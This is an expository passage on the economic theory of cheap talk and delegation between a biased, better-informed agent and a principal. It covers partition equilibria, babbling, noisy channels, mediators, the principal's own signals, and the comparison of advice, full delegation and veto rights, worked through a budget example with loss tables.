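# Cheap talk and delegation: how much to ask of, and leave to, a partially aligned advisor or agent

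## What problem do these models study?

Economic theory studies cheap talk and delegation in situations where one person has the right to make a decision and another knows more about it. The problem is difficult mainly because the two may want different things. Cheap talk is advice that costs nothing to give, cannot be verified and binds nobody. Aumann and Hart (2003) call it "plain conversation" in *Long Cheap Talk*. Delegation means letting the better informed person make the decision, with or without limits on what that person may choose.

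Suppose a manager sets the yearly budget of one division in her firm. The right budget depends on how good the division's projects are, and the division head knows this far better than she does. Whatever the right budget is, he would like somewhat more, though not so much that his projects couldn't absorb it. The manager can ask him for a figure and then decide for herself, let him set the budget, or let him choose any budget up to a ceiling. Economists want to know which of these serves her best, and how the answer changes as his taste for extra money grows.

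The same structure also appears outside corporate budgets. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes spending on a public project, where both sides want to spend close to the right amount but the informed side leans towards spending more. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) starts with equipment operators who know which machine a job needs but don't pay for the machine, and a health service that relies on doctors who tend to overdiagnose certain conditions. The examples in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) include a board and its management, a thesis advisor and a student, and a supranational authority and a member country.

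### The people and what they know

The manager is the *principal*, the person whose interests the decision should serve and who starts with the right to decide. The division head is the *agent*. When an agent only speaks and the principal decides, he is called an *advisor*. Much of the literature calls the advisor the "sender" and the principal the "receiver". The *state* is the fact that determines the best action, which here is the budget the projects merit. Only the division head knows the state, so it is his *private information*.

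In the standard models, the principal doesn't know the state, but she knows which states are possible, how likely each one is, and exactly how the agent's wishes differ from her own. That difference is the *bias*, written b: the distance between the action the agent wants and the action the principal would want if she knew the state. Knowing the bias exactly is a strong assumption, and some later models drop it.

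A bias of this kind leaves the two people's interests partly aligned, because both want a larger budget when the projects are better. Sobel points out that cheap talk cannot work without something like this. If all possible advisors, whatever they know, rank the principal's actions in the same order, they will all send whichever message leads to the top-ranked action, and the principal will learn nothing from it. For example, job applicants of low ability want the high wage as much as those of high ability do, so all of them will claim to be good employees, and a firm learns nothing by asking (an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the subject uses the same example). But a division head with poor projects wants a smaller budget than one with excellent projects, so what he says may carry some information.

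### The running example

A good deal of the arithmetic in this field uses one special case, the "uniform-quadratic" example, which Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces to Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The state s lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The action a can be any number. The two losses are

- for the principal, (a − s)²
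- for the agent, (a − s − b)²

so the principal's ideal action is s and the agent's is s + b. Set b = 0.1. If the scale from 0 to 1 stands for budgets from nothing to 10 million dollars, the head always wants one million more than a fully informed manager would grant. When the state is 0.4, she would want to spend 4 million and he would want to spend 5.

Squaring the distance makes large misses count heavily and small ones hardly at all, and it keeps the mathematics short. A principal who is unsure of the state does best to choose the mean of the states she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. Her expected loss is then the variance of her remaining uncertainty. If she hears nothing, she picks 0.5 and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The square root of that is 0.29, so in budget terms her typical miss is about 2.9 million. If she learned the state exactly, her loss would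 be zero.

The manager judges an arrangement by its average loss because she must choose it before she knows the state, and which arrangement is better can depend on the state. Suppose she either ignores the head and picks 0.5, or lets him choose and he picks s + 0.1. When the state is 0.5, her loss is zero if she ignores him and 0.01 if she lets him choose. When the state is 0.9, her loss is 0.16 if she ignores him and still 0.01 if she lets him choose. Weighting the loss in each state by its probability and adding up gives an average loss of 0.083 for ignoring him and 0.01 for letting him choose. This average already reflects a cautious manager's greater concern about bad cases, because the loss is squared and a miss of 0.4 therefore counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 0.1.

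The agent's average loss is worth working out too. Suppose the manager keeps the decision and always picks the mean of the state given what she has heard. Her errors then cancel out on average, the cross term in the square vanishes, and what remains is

average of (a − s − b)² = average of (a − s)² + b².

The head's and the manager's average losses differ by a constant 0.01, however much he tells her. So before he learns the state, he wants her to be well informed as much as she does. Their interests conflict once he knows the state, because he then gains by nudging her decision upwards. Crawford and Sobel therefore compare the possible outcomes of communication as judged before the advisor has observed anything.

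### Why the answer has to be an equilibrium

Suppose the manager takes the head's figure at face value. When the state is 0.4, the head reports 0.5 and she spends 0.5, which is exactly what he wanted. If she knows about his bias, she will start to subtract 0.1 from every report. If he expects this, he will add 0.2 instead of 0.1. She can then subtract 0.2, and so on, and neither ever has a reason to stop adjusting.

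Economists look instead for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies and beliefs in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour and beliefs follow Bayes' rule. A strategy here is a complete plan. The agent's plan fixes a message for every state, and the principal's plan fixes an action for every message. Bayes' rule governs what the principal believes after she hears a message m. In the version with finitely many states,

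probability of s given m = (prior probability of s × probability that the agent sends m in state s) ÷ (the same product, summed over all states).

She gives a state more weight the more likely it was to begin with and the more likely the agent was to send this message in that state. The rule requires her beliefs to match how the agent actually behaves, so he cannot systematically fool her in equilibrium.

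Suppose the head plans to say "low" when the state is below 0.5 and "high" when it is above. By Bayes' rule, the manager should then spend 0.25 when she hears "low" and 0.75 when she hears "high". This plan is not an equilibrium, because the head sometimes does better by departing from it. If the state is 0.45, he wants a budget of 0.55, which is 0.20 away from what "high" would get him and 0.30 away from what "low" would get him. So he says "high", as does every head whose state is between 0.4 and 0.5. A similar plan with a different dividing line can be an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the advisor reveals only which of several intervals contains the state (a *partition equilibrium*).

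The advisor may convey nothing useful in equilibrium. As Sobel notes, every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium also has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the advisor's messages are unrelated to the state and the principal ignores them. Neither can do better by changing behavior alone, because the advisor can't influence a principal who ignores him and she can't learn anything from uninformative messages. This holds even when b = 0 and the two people want exactly the same thing.

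### Advice, delegation, and delegation within limits

Under *retained control*, the manager decides, with or without advice. She hears the head's message, forms a belief and picks the budget that is best for her given that belief. She doesn't need to be able to commit in advance, because at each step she does what she wants to do at that point.

*Full delegation* lets the head take any action. In the running example, he picks s + 0.1, and the manager loses 0.01 in every state. Every decision uses all of the head's information but differs from the manager's ideal by the amount of the bias.

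Unlike advice, delegation also requires *commitment*, the principal's ability to bind herself in advance not to overrule the agent. Suppose the head sets the budget at 0.6. The manager can now work out that the state is 0.5, and she would like to cut the budget to 0.5. If she has the power to do so, and he knows it, his choice of 0.6 is only a message, and the two of them are back to cheap talk with all its difficulties. In Aghion and Tirole's definition of delegation, the agent picks his preferred project and the principal cannot overrule him, as when an employee's contract gives him an irrevocable right to make a particular decision.

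Delegation within limits also relies on commitment. The manager fixes in advance the actions the head may take (his *delegation set*), and the head then chooses freely among them. Khodabakhsh and colleagues note that for the equipment operator, the limit is a budget. A list of permitted budgets can replace any rule that assigns a definite budget to each possible report. If the manager announces such a rule, the head will pick the budget he likes best among those it offers and send the report that produces it. He would end up with the same budget if he chose directly from a list of them.

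A principal who keeps the right to decide but knows too little to use it may approve whatever the agent proposes. This situation is common, and it works more like delegation than retained control, because the agent has what Aghion and Tirole call *real authority*.

### What these models leave out

The manager in these models has fewer tools than most real managers. She cannot make the head's pay depend on how the budget turns out. The head cannot show her evidence or commit in advance to a way of reporting. Each of these restrictions separates the models from a related branch of theory.

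If the principal can tie pay to results, the problem becomes one of incentive contracts, which Holmström (1979) studied when she sees the payoff and perhaps some imperfect measure of what the agent did. In disclosure games, which Kartik traces to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, the advisor can withhold evidence but cannot lie. In the simplest versions, the advisor ends up revealing everything. The head with the best projects proves it, the head with the next best then does the same, and so on, until the manager infers from silence that the projects are the worst possible. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied in a 2011 article, the advisor commits to a reporting rule before he learns the state. In the running example, he would commit to complete honesty because his average loss equals the manager's plus a constant.

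Aghion and Tirole offer two justifications for ruling out incentive pay. The agent may be so averse to income risk that money cannot influence his choices, or the principal's benefit may be something that no contract can refer to. In either case, the agent gets a constant wage. They assume extreme risk aversion for ease of exposition and later show that the model can accommodate monetary incentives, so the restriction is a simplification, not a claim that firms never pay bonuses.

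The restriction on evidence depends on what kind of knowledge the agent has. Aghion and Tirole call information *hard* if the other party can verify it without effort or expense once she has it, as with a signed order from a customer. *Soft* information, such as the head's feeling that a product will sell in three years' time, is information she cannot verify and has to treat as a suggestion. Cheap talk is a model of soft information. Kartik treats lying with no drawbacks for the liar and lying that is impossible as the two ends of a continuum. Most real reporting falls somewhere in between, because an audit may catch the lie, cooking the numbers takes time, and experiments suggest that many people simply dislike lying. A budget request that mixes invoices with forecasts is not pure cheap talk, so we should expect the models to fit it only in part.

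### Where the models came from

In 1951, Herbert Simon defined authority as a boss's right to select a worker's actions from within a range that the worker accepts. The modern theory of delegation goes back to Bengt Holmström, who submitted his dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, to Stanford in December 1977, circulated the working paper *On the Theory of Delegation* in 1980 and published the theory in 1984. Crawford and Sobel, who cite that working paper, published their model of communication in 1982. Its central theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof and supplied a correct proof. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey independently developed a similar game, in which the two players may disagree about probabilities as well as outcomes. Their working paper, *A Two-Person Game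 of Information Transmission*, is dated March 1980, but it was not published in a journal until 2007. Aghion and Tirole (1997) added the question of who becomes informed. In their model, both parties must spend effort to learn what the projects are worth, and who has the right to decide affects how hard each of them tries.

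## How much can a biased advisor credibly say?

### Why full honesty unravels

As the previous section showed, the head adds b to any figure the manager takes at face value, and adds more if she corrects for it. The same problem arises with any code that gives each state its own message. The manager would learn the state s and spend exactly s, so the head would gain by sending the message for state s + b instead (or for state 1, if s + b is above 1). When b is above zero, therefore, no equilibrium reveals the state exactly.

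The head can do this because there is always a slightly higher state to imitate. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) describes a version of the game with only three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1. In that version, full honesty is an equilibrium for any bias below 1/4. With a bias of 0.1, the head in state 0 wants 0.1. Honesty gets him 0, which is 0.1 too low, while the smallest available lie gets him 0.5, which is 0.4 too high.

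When the state can be any number between 0 and 1, the head can obtain only a limited number of well-separated budgets in equilibrium. For any two of these budgets, there is a state s* in which he is indifferent between them, so his ideal there, s* + b, lies halfway between the two. He asks for the lower one only in states up to s*. The manager knows this and spends the average of the states she thinks possible, so the lower budget is at most s*. It is therefore at least b below the halfway point, and the higher budget is at least b above it, which puts the two at least 2b apart. With b = 0.1, that gap is at least 2 million dollars, so only a few budgets fit on a scale of 10 million.

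### Where the boundaries must lie

Since the head's ideal rises with the state, the states in which he asks for a given budget form an interval. The boundaries of these intervals are 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. When the manager hears that the state is between t₀ and t₁, she spends the midpoint, (t₀ + t₁)/2, and she does the same for the other intervals.

At each boundary the head must be indifferent between the two neighbouring budgets. If he strictly preferred the higher one, so would a head whose state is just below the boundary, and that head would cross over. This is why the dividing line of 0.5 failed earlier. Indifference at tᵢ means that his ideal, tᵢ + b, is halfway between the two midpoints:

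tᵢ + b = ½ [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The head is biased upwards, so he will claim the next interval unless its midpoint would get him more money than he wants, and the interval has to be wide enough for that to happen. As a result, the manager learns a good deal from a modest request and little from a large one. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the same rule with the bias in the opposite direction, so that each interval is shorter than the one below it by the same amount. He also notes that the words don't matter, and that the advisor could just as well use the names of football teams.

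The lengths must add up to 1. If the first is ℓ, the total is Nℓ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), so

ℓ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1).

An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if ℓ is positive, which requires 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Solving for N, the largest possible number of intervals is

−1/2 + (1/2)·√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

An equilibrium with two intervals exists only if b < 1/4. At higher values of b, and at 1/4 itself, the only equilibrium is babbling, where the message conveys no information, even though the manager and the head still agree that better projects deserve more money.

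With b = 0.1 the expression is 1.79, so two intervals fit. The first has length 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the second 0.7. The head says "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the manager spends 1.5 million or 6.5 million accordingly. In state 0.3 the head wants 4 million, halfway between the two budgets. In state 0.29 he wants 3.9 million but says "low" and gets 1.5 million. In state 0.31 he says "high" and gets 6.5 million, although the projects merit 3.1 million and he wants only 4.1 million.

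### What the advice is worth

A manager who knows only that the state lies in an interval of length L has an expected squared error of L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. Her average loss is therefore the sum of L³/12 over all the intervals. For b = 0.1 this is (0.027 + 0.343)/12 = 0.0308, compared with 0.0833 when she hears nothing. Her typical error falls from about 2.9 million to about 1.8 million.

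For N intervals whose lengths rise in steps of 4b, the sum works out to

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is her loss with N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. Adding intervals shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Going from N − 1 to N intervals lowers her total loss exactly when 2bN(N − 1) < 1. This is also the condition for the Nth interval to fit, so she does best with as many intervals as can fit.

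When b is small, the largest N is close to 1/√(2b), so each of the two terms is about b/6 and the loss is about b/3. Halving a small bias therefore halves the loss from relying on advice.

| Bias b | Most intervals | Their lengths | Principal's average loss | b/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.0133 |
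| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.0159 | 0.0167 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.0267 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.0308 | 0.0333 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 | 0.0400 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.0608 | 0.0667 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The step of 4b is specific to this example, in which all states are equally likely and losses are symmetric. Moreno de Barreda (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that when the states are equally likely, the intervals are the same for any symmetric loss that rises at an increasing rate with the size of the miss, not just squared loss. Crawford and Sobel showed that partitions arise in much more general settings and that, under further assumptions, the principal also does better in those settings as the two sides' preferences converge.

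### Many equilibria, and how to choose among them

For each bias, the table lists the equilibrium with the most intervals. At b = 0.01 that equilibrium has seven, but there are also equilibria with six, five, and so on down to babbling. They coexist because a message means only what the manager takes it to mean. If she treats every report as either "low" or "high", the head gains nothing from finer wording, and if he never uses finer wording, she has no reason to listen for it.

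Before the state is known, the head and the manager both want the finest partition. The head's average loss is the manager's plus b², as the previous section showed, so the same partition is best for both on average. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) gives a regularity condition under which this ranking holds beyond the running example. Roughly, the condition is that lengthening the first interval moves every later boundary up. There is then exactly one equilibrium for each feasible number of intervals, and both sides' expected payoffs rise with that number.

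Chen and colleagues don't find it compelling to assume that the two will settle on the equilibrium both prefer before the state is known, because the head already knows the state when he speaks. With b = 0.1, a head in state 0.4 wants 0.5, which is what babbling gives him, whereas the two-interval equilibrium gives him 0.65. Every head with a state between 0.225 and 0.475, a quarter of all cases, prefers babbling. A finer partition also isn't better for the manager in every state. With b = 0.05, the two-interval equilibrium tells her whether the state is above or below 0.4, while the three-interval equilibrium has boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467, so learning that the state is in the middle interval leaves her unsure of that.

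The standard methods for discarding implausible equilibria don't help, because they only restrict what the listener may believe after a message she never expected to hear. When talk is free, a babbling head can pick at random from all possible messages, so no message is unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 that some messages always remain unused and that listeners should take them literally under certain conditions. But in the running example, his test rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

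Chen and colleagues propose a weaker test, called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if a head in the lowest state, 0, whose projects are worthless, would not want to prove his state even if he could. With b = 0.1, this head wants 0.1, and proof would get him 0, which is 0.1 away from what he wants. Babbling gets him 0.5, which is 0.4 away, so he would rather prove his state, and babbling fails. The two-interval equilibrium gets him 0.15, which is only 0.05 away, so it passes.

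In general, the lowest head would get ℓ/2, where ℓ is the length of the first interval, and he prefers this to 0 as long as ℓ is no more than 4b. Substituting the formula for ℓ gives 2bN(N + 1) ≥ 1, which holds exactly when there is no room for another interval, so only the finest equilibrium passes. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for every game that meets the regularity condition. Without the condition, the finest equilibria still pass, but others may too. In the three-state game, full honesty passes, and so does an equilibrium in which the head reveals state 0 and lumps the other two together.

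The test involves a proof that the head can't actually give, but Chen and colleagues offer one justification for using it. Suppose there is a small chance that the head is simply honest and the manager simply credulous. As this chance shrinks to zero, the equilibria of the altered game that also meet a monotonicity requirement approach ones that pass the test. A small cost of lying has the same effect. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach a single equilibrium in a different way. They require both players to use monotonic strategies, so that the order of messages follows the order of states and actions, and then repeatedly eliminate dominated strategies. Under the regularity condition, one equilibrium survives, and players who keep adjusting to each other's latest behaviour also arrive at it.

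These arguments all add something that pure cheap talk lacks, such as a few honest people or an agreed order of messages. Such additions are reasonable for a manager and a division head who share a language in which "more" means more. Still, the manager loses at least 0.0308 if she asks once and decides for herself, and she keeps the loss that low only if the two have found the right code.

### Noise, conversation and mediators

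The manager can get somewhat more information from the head, while keeping the decision, by making the channel between them less reliable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea to a 1991 example by Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would not.

Their own model has an equivalent version in which messages can get lost. Let b = 0.1 and suppose that one message in 126 disappears. The head sends nothing if the state is below 0.04, "middle" if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and "high" if it is above 0.32. The manager can trust any message that arrives, and she spends 0.18 after "middle" and 0.66 after "high". If nothing arrives, the state is probably very low, but a message may have been lost. Silence is genuine in five cases out of six, with an average state of 0.02, and in the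 sixth case the state averages 0.5. She therefore spends 0.1.

The chance of lost mail makes silence attractive to heads in the lowest states. If mail never got lost, silence would get them only 0.02. A head in state 0.04, who wants 0.14, would much prefer to send "middle" and get 0.18. With the noise, silence gets him 0.1, so he is indifferent. The three intervals would reduce the manager's loss to 0.0280 if she still received every message. Because some messages are lost and she must allow for that, her loss is 0.0300, which is still below 0.0308.

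Blume and colleagues show that a small amount of noise helps at every bias below 1/2 except those equal to 1/(2N²) for whole numbers N above 1, such as 1/8 and 1/18. Between 1/4 and 1/2, where cheap talk without noise conveys nothing, any amount of noise makes some communication possible.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that a longer conversation can achieve something similar with a perfectly reliable channel. In the conversation that Blume and colleagues describe, the two sides first speak at the same time, jointly generating a random outcome that neither can influence. This outcome decides whether the head will say more. For b = 0.1, the conversation could run as follows.

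1. The head says whether the state is below or above 0.2. At the same moment, each side names a whole number from 1 to 9, picked at random. They add the numbers and divide by 9, and the meeting is a "success" if the remainder is 4 or less, which has a probability of 5/9.
2. If he said "below", she spends 0.1 whatever the numbers were.
3. If he said "above" and the meeting was a success, he goes on to say whether the state is below or above 0.4, and she spends 0.3 or 0.7.
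4. If he said "above" and the meeting failed, she learns nothing more and spends 0.6.

A head in state 0.2 wants 0.3. If he says "below", he misses by 0.2 for certain, a loss of 0.04. If he says "above", he has a 5/9 chance of getting exactly what he wants and a 4/9 chance of missing by 0.3, which also gives an average loss of 0.04. Heads in lower states prefer to say "below" and those in higher states "above", so the first message is credible. The manager's average loss is again 0.0300.

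The gamble works because the head dislikes risk. His average miss after saying "above" would be only 0.13, so a head whose losses were proportional to distance would take the chance. But Blume and colleagues point out that lost mail can help even with such losses.

The third possibility is a neutral *mediator*, who hears the head in private and then recommends a budget that the manager is free to ignore. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) explain that an honest go-between who only passes messages on, or leaves some out, adds nothing, because the head could leave them out himself. A useful mediator has to randomize. One optimal rule works like the lost mail. For b = 0.1, if the head reports a state above 0.32, the mediator recommends 0.66 with probability 125/126 and 0.1 with probability 1/126. The head is willing to report truthfully, and the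 manager is willing to follow each recommendation because it equals the average state given that she hears it.

With the best mediator, the manager's loss is b(1 − b)/3 for any bias b up to 1/2. At b = 0.1 this is 0.0300, so the lost mail and the two-round conversation above do as well as any mediator. Goltsman and colleagues prove that a two-stage conversation matches the best mediator whenever b is below 1/8. Between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed limit on its length can match it. Above 1/2, even a mediator can't improve on babbling.

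The mediator helps her very little at small biases, because her loss from plain advice is about b/3 and the mediator can reduce it by only about b²/3. At b = 0.1 the reduction is under 3 percent. It is larger where plain advice does badly. Her loss falls from 0.0608 to 0.0533 at b = 0.2 and from 0.0833 to 0.0625 at b = 0.25.

These arrangements also require some discipline. A manager who receives no message will want to phone the head, and if the phone line is reliable, they are back to ordinary cheap talk. After a failed meeting, she would like to hear more, and the conversation doesn't resume only because both sides expect further talk to be uninformative. A mediator avoids both problems if he is trustworthy and the two sides have no other way to talk. A later section covers a different remedy, consulting a second advisor.

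### A better informed manager may hear less

So far the manager has known only what the head tells her. Moreno de Barreda shows that having some information of her own can leave her worse off, even though she could use it to check what he says.

The simplest example has three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and a bias of 1/3. A manager with no information of her own can learn from the head whether the state is 0. When it is, the head wants her to choose 0.33. She chooses 0 if he reports that state and 0.75, the average of the other two, if he denies it. Since 0 is closer to his ideal, he tells the truth, and her average loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

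The manager now also has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. If the head claims in state 0 that the state is higher, her signal will probably be 0, and she will choose 1/2, the lower of the two states his claim leaves open. Otherwise her signal will be 1/2, and she will choose 0.65. Both choices are closer to his preferred 0.33 than the 0.75 she chose without a signal, and he now loses less by lying than by telling the truth. The manager can therefore no longer believe him and has only her signal to go on, so her average loss rises to 6/85, or about 0.071.

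In the running example, the manager's signal affects the head's incentives in two ways. First, it pulls her decision towards the truth, which limits how far an exaggeration can overshoot. The pull is stronger after a vague message, because she then relies more on her signal, so vague high claims become more attractive. Second, the head can no longer predict exactly what she will do. He dislikes this risk, which is also greater after a vague message, so it gives him a reason to be precise. Moreno de Barreda proves that when losses are squared, for any bias above zero, a sufficiently precise signal makes the first effect outweigh the second and ends communication altogether.

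Whether the manager loses overall depends on how good the signal is. With b = 0.05 and a signal whose normally distributed error has a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly her uncertainty before anyone speaks, the boundaries move from 0.133 and 0.467 down to 0.086 and 0.39, which widens the already wide top interval. If she ignored the signal, the coarser advice would raise her loss from 0.0159 to 0.0213. Using the signal brings her loss back down to 0.0162, still slightly higher than it was originally. The signal lowers her loss overall only when the standard deviation is below about 0.17. Below about 0.09 the head tells her nothing, but her signal is then precise enough that she hardly needs him.

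The harm in this case is only about 2 percent, and it depends on the setting. When b is 1/4 or more, the head would tell the manager nothing without a signal, so a signal can only help. If the head is much more risk-averse than the manager, the second effect can outweigh the first. In one of Moreno de Barreda's examples, with b = 1/4, the signal makes a little communication possible where there had been none. She also cites earlier models in which the listener's information improves communication, for instance because it complements what the advisor knows or lets the listener cross-check an advisor who wants to seem honest.

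Where the signal does hurt, the manager would like to promise not to look at it, but she can't do so credibly, because once the head has spoken, looking can only improve her decision. Making the signal expensive doesn't necessarily solve this. At some intermediate prices she buys it after a vague message but not after a precise one, and for biases between 1/12 and 1/4 the head then reveals even less than he would if the signal were free.

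## When is it better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice?

With a bias of 0.1, a manager who asks for advice and then decides for herself loses at least 0.0308 on average, and an ideal mediator reduces this only to 0.0300. If she lets the division head set the budget, she loses 0.0100. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that this ranking is common. In its model, a principal does better by handing the decision to a better informed agent than by asking him for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

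### Why advice costs more than delegation

When the agent's bias b is small, the manager's expected loss is b² if she delegates and about b/3 if she asks for advice. Halving the bias therefore halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter. At b = 0.01, the loss is 0.0033 with advice and 0.0001 with delegation. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains that the bias in what the agent communicates is an order of magnitude larger than the bias in what he would decide.

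The difference comes from the gaps between the budgets that the head can obtain by giving advice. With b = 0.1 there are only two, 0.15 and 0.65. In states from 0.05 to 0.55, his ideal lies between them. If he could choose freely, the budget would always be 0.1 too high for the manager. With only two budgets available, he asks for the one nearer his ideal, and the manager's error ranges from 0.15 too little to 0.35 too much. The error still averages 0.1 too much, but its square averages 0.031 instead of 0.01. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) gives the general argument. When all states are equally likely, removing a stretch from the middle of the agent's options leaves the average error unchanged but adds variance, which hurts both sides. Across all states, a manager who takes advice gets the budget right on average, but her individual errors are much larger than under delegation.

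For the running example, the proof that delegation always beats informative advice takes only a few lines. With N intervals, the manager's loss from advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

Advice is informative only if N is at least 2. Then N² − 1 is at least 3, so the second term is at least b². The first term is positive, so the total loss from advice is more than b², the loss from delegation. With exactly two intervals, the difference is 1/48 at any bias.

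Once b reaches 1/4, advice conveys no information, so a manager who keeps the decision can do no better than pick 0.5, for an expected loss of 1/12. Delegating gives her a loss of b², which is smaller as long as b < 0.289. She should therefore delegate when b is between 0.25 and 0.289, even though the advisor's advice would be uninformative, and decide alone when b is above 0.289.

Delegation beats mediated advice unless the bias b is high. The loss from delegation is b², which is smaller than the best mediator's loss of b(1 − b)/3 exactly when b is below 1/4.

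| Bias b | Advice | Best mediator | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.28 | 0.0833 | 0.0672 | 0.0784 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 |

The head always prefers to make the decision himself, so the manager doesn't have to persuade him to accept it. At b = 0.1, his loss falls from 0.0408 under advice to zero under delegation.

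### Bias relative to uncertainty

The figure of 0.289 is the standard deviation of the state. With squared losses, a manager who decides without information loses the variance of the state, and one who delegates loses b², so delegating beats guessing whenever the bias is smaller than the standard deviation, however the states are distributed. This is the simplest case of Dessein's condition, which compares the conflict of interest with the principal's uncertainty.

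Suppose the manager oversees two divisions, and both heads want to spend 1 million more than she does. One division is new, and its projects could merit anything from nothing to 10 million. The other is well established, and she knows it merits between 4 and 5 million. She should let the first head decide, because he will overspend by 1 million, whereas her typical miss would be at least 1.8 million if she kept the decision. She should set the second division's budget herself at 4.5 million, because its head knows little that she doesn't and her choice will typically be off by only 0.29 million.

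Dessein (2000) notes, in a working paper also called *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that her attitude to risk matters too. If her losses were proportional to the size of the miss, her average loss would be b if she delegated and 1/4 if she picked 0.5, so she would stop delegating when b reached 0.25. With squared losses she keeps delegating until b reaches 0.289, because delegation replaces errors of unpredictable size with an error of constant size.

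### Keeping a veto

Many principals delegate but keep a right of veto. The head proposes a budget, and the manager can only approve it or fall back on a default, such as last year's budget. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, even though she would use it only when she preferred the default.

Suppose b = 0.1 and the default is 0.5. If the head always proposed his ideal, the manager could work out the state from his proposal. She would then veto proposals in states between 0.4 and 0.6, where the default is closer to the state than the proposal is. A head in state 0.55 wants 0.65, but an honest proposal would get him only 0.5, so he has a reason to propose what a head with better projects would.

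Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, give a procedure for constructing every equilibrium of this game. The most informative one looks like this:

| State s | Budget | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | s + 0.1 | 0.0100 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 (the default) | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0133 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0233 |
| above 0.8 | s + 0.1 | 0.0100 |

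The manager is willing to approve 0.7 because the states in which the head proposes it average 0.6, which is as close to 0.7 as to the default. The veto helps her in states between 0.4 and 0.5, but it hurts her more in states between 0.5 and 0.8. There the head makes his proposals less precise to get them approved, so she loses some of the benefit of what he knows. Her average loss is 0.0113, compared with 0.0100 under full delegation, and she still overspends by 1 million on average.

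Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe the same general pattern, in which cheap talk loses information, full delegation leads to excessive actions, and a veto has both problems. Dessein's comparison used the most informative veto equilibrium known at the time, and they prove that no other is more informative. They apply the model to a patient who can refuse a treatment but can't prescribe one. If the doctor gains from treating more, he overtreats and also misreports the diagnosis to avoid a refusal. The misreporting can do more harm than the overtreatment.

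How much a veto hurts or helps depends on the default. Mylovanov restates Dessein's result for the case where all states are equally likely and the default is p₀. Full delegation is better than keeping a veto at any bias up to (1 − p₀)/3, which is 0.167 for a default of 0.5. At larger biases, the veto is better if the principal is not too risk-averse.

The distribution of states also matters. In Marino (2007), *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, a veto can beat delegation at any feasible bias if it stops the agent from proposing poor projects he would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are likely enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the disagreement with Dessein to the assumed distribution. In the example above, the veto beats full delegation if the state falls between 0.4 and 0.5 more than a quarter of the time, with the other states still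 equally likely, because the range where the veto helps then comes up often enough.

A manager who can choose the default herself can do better than under full delegation. If b = 0.1 and she sets the default at 0.9, the head proposes his ideal budget in every state up to 0.8 and proposes 0.9 in every higher state. The manager approves each proposal, because a veto would set the budget at 0.9, which is either further above what she wants or the same as the proposal. Her loss is 0.0087, which is less than under full delegation. The default acts as a ceiling on the head's choice, and the next section examines such ceilings. Mylovanov shows that when the agent's bias always points in the same direction, the right default can reproduce the outcome of any list of permitted actions. But the principal must give up nearly all other ways of overruling the agent, because she would otherwise use them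 to correct for his bias.

### Handing the decision to someone in between

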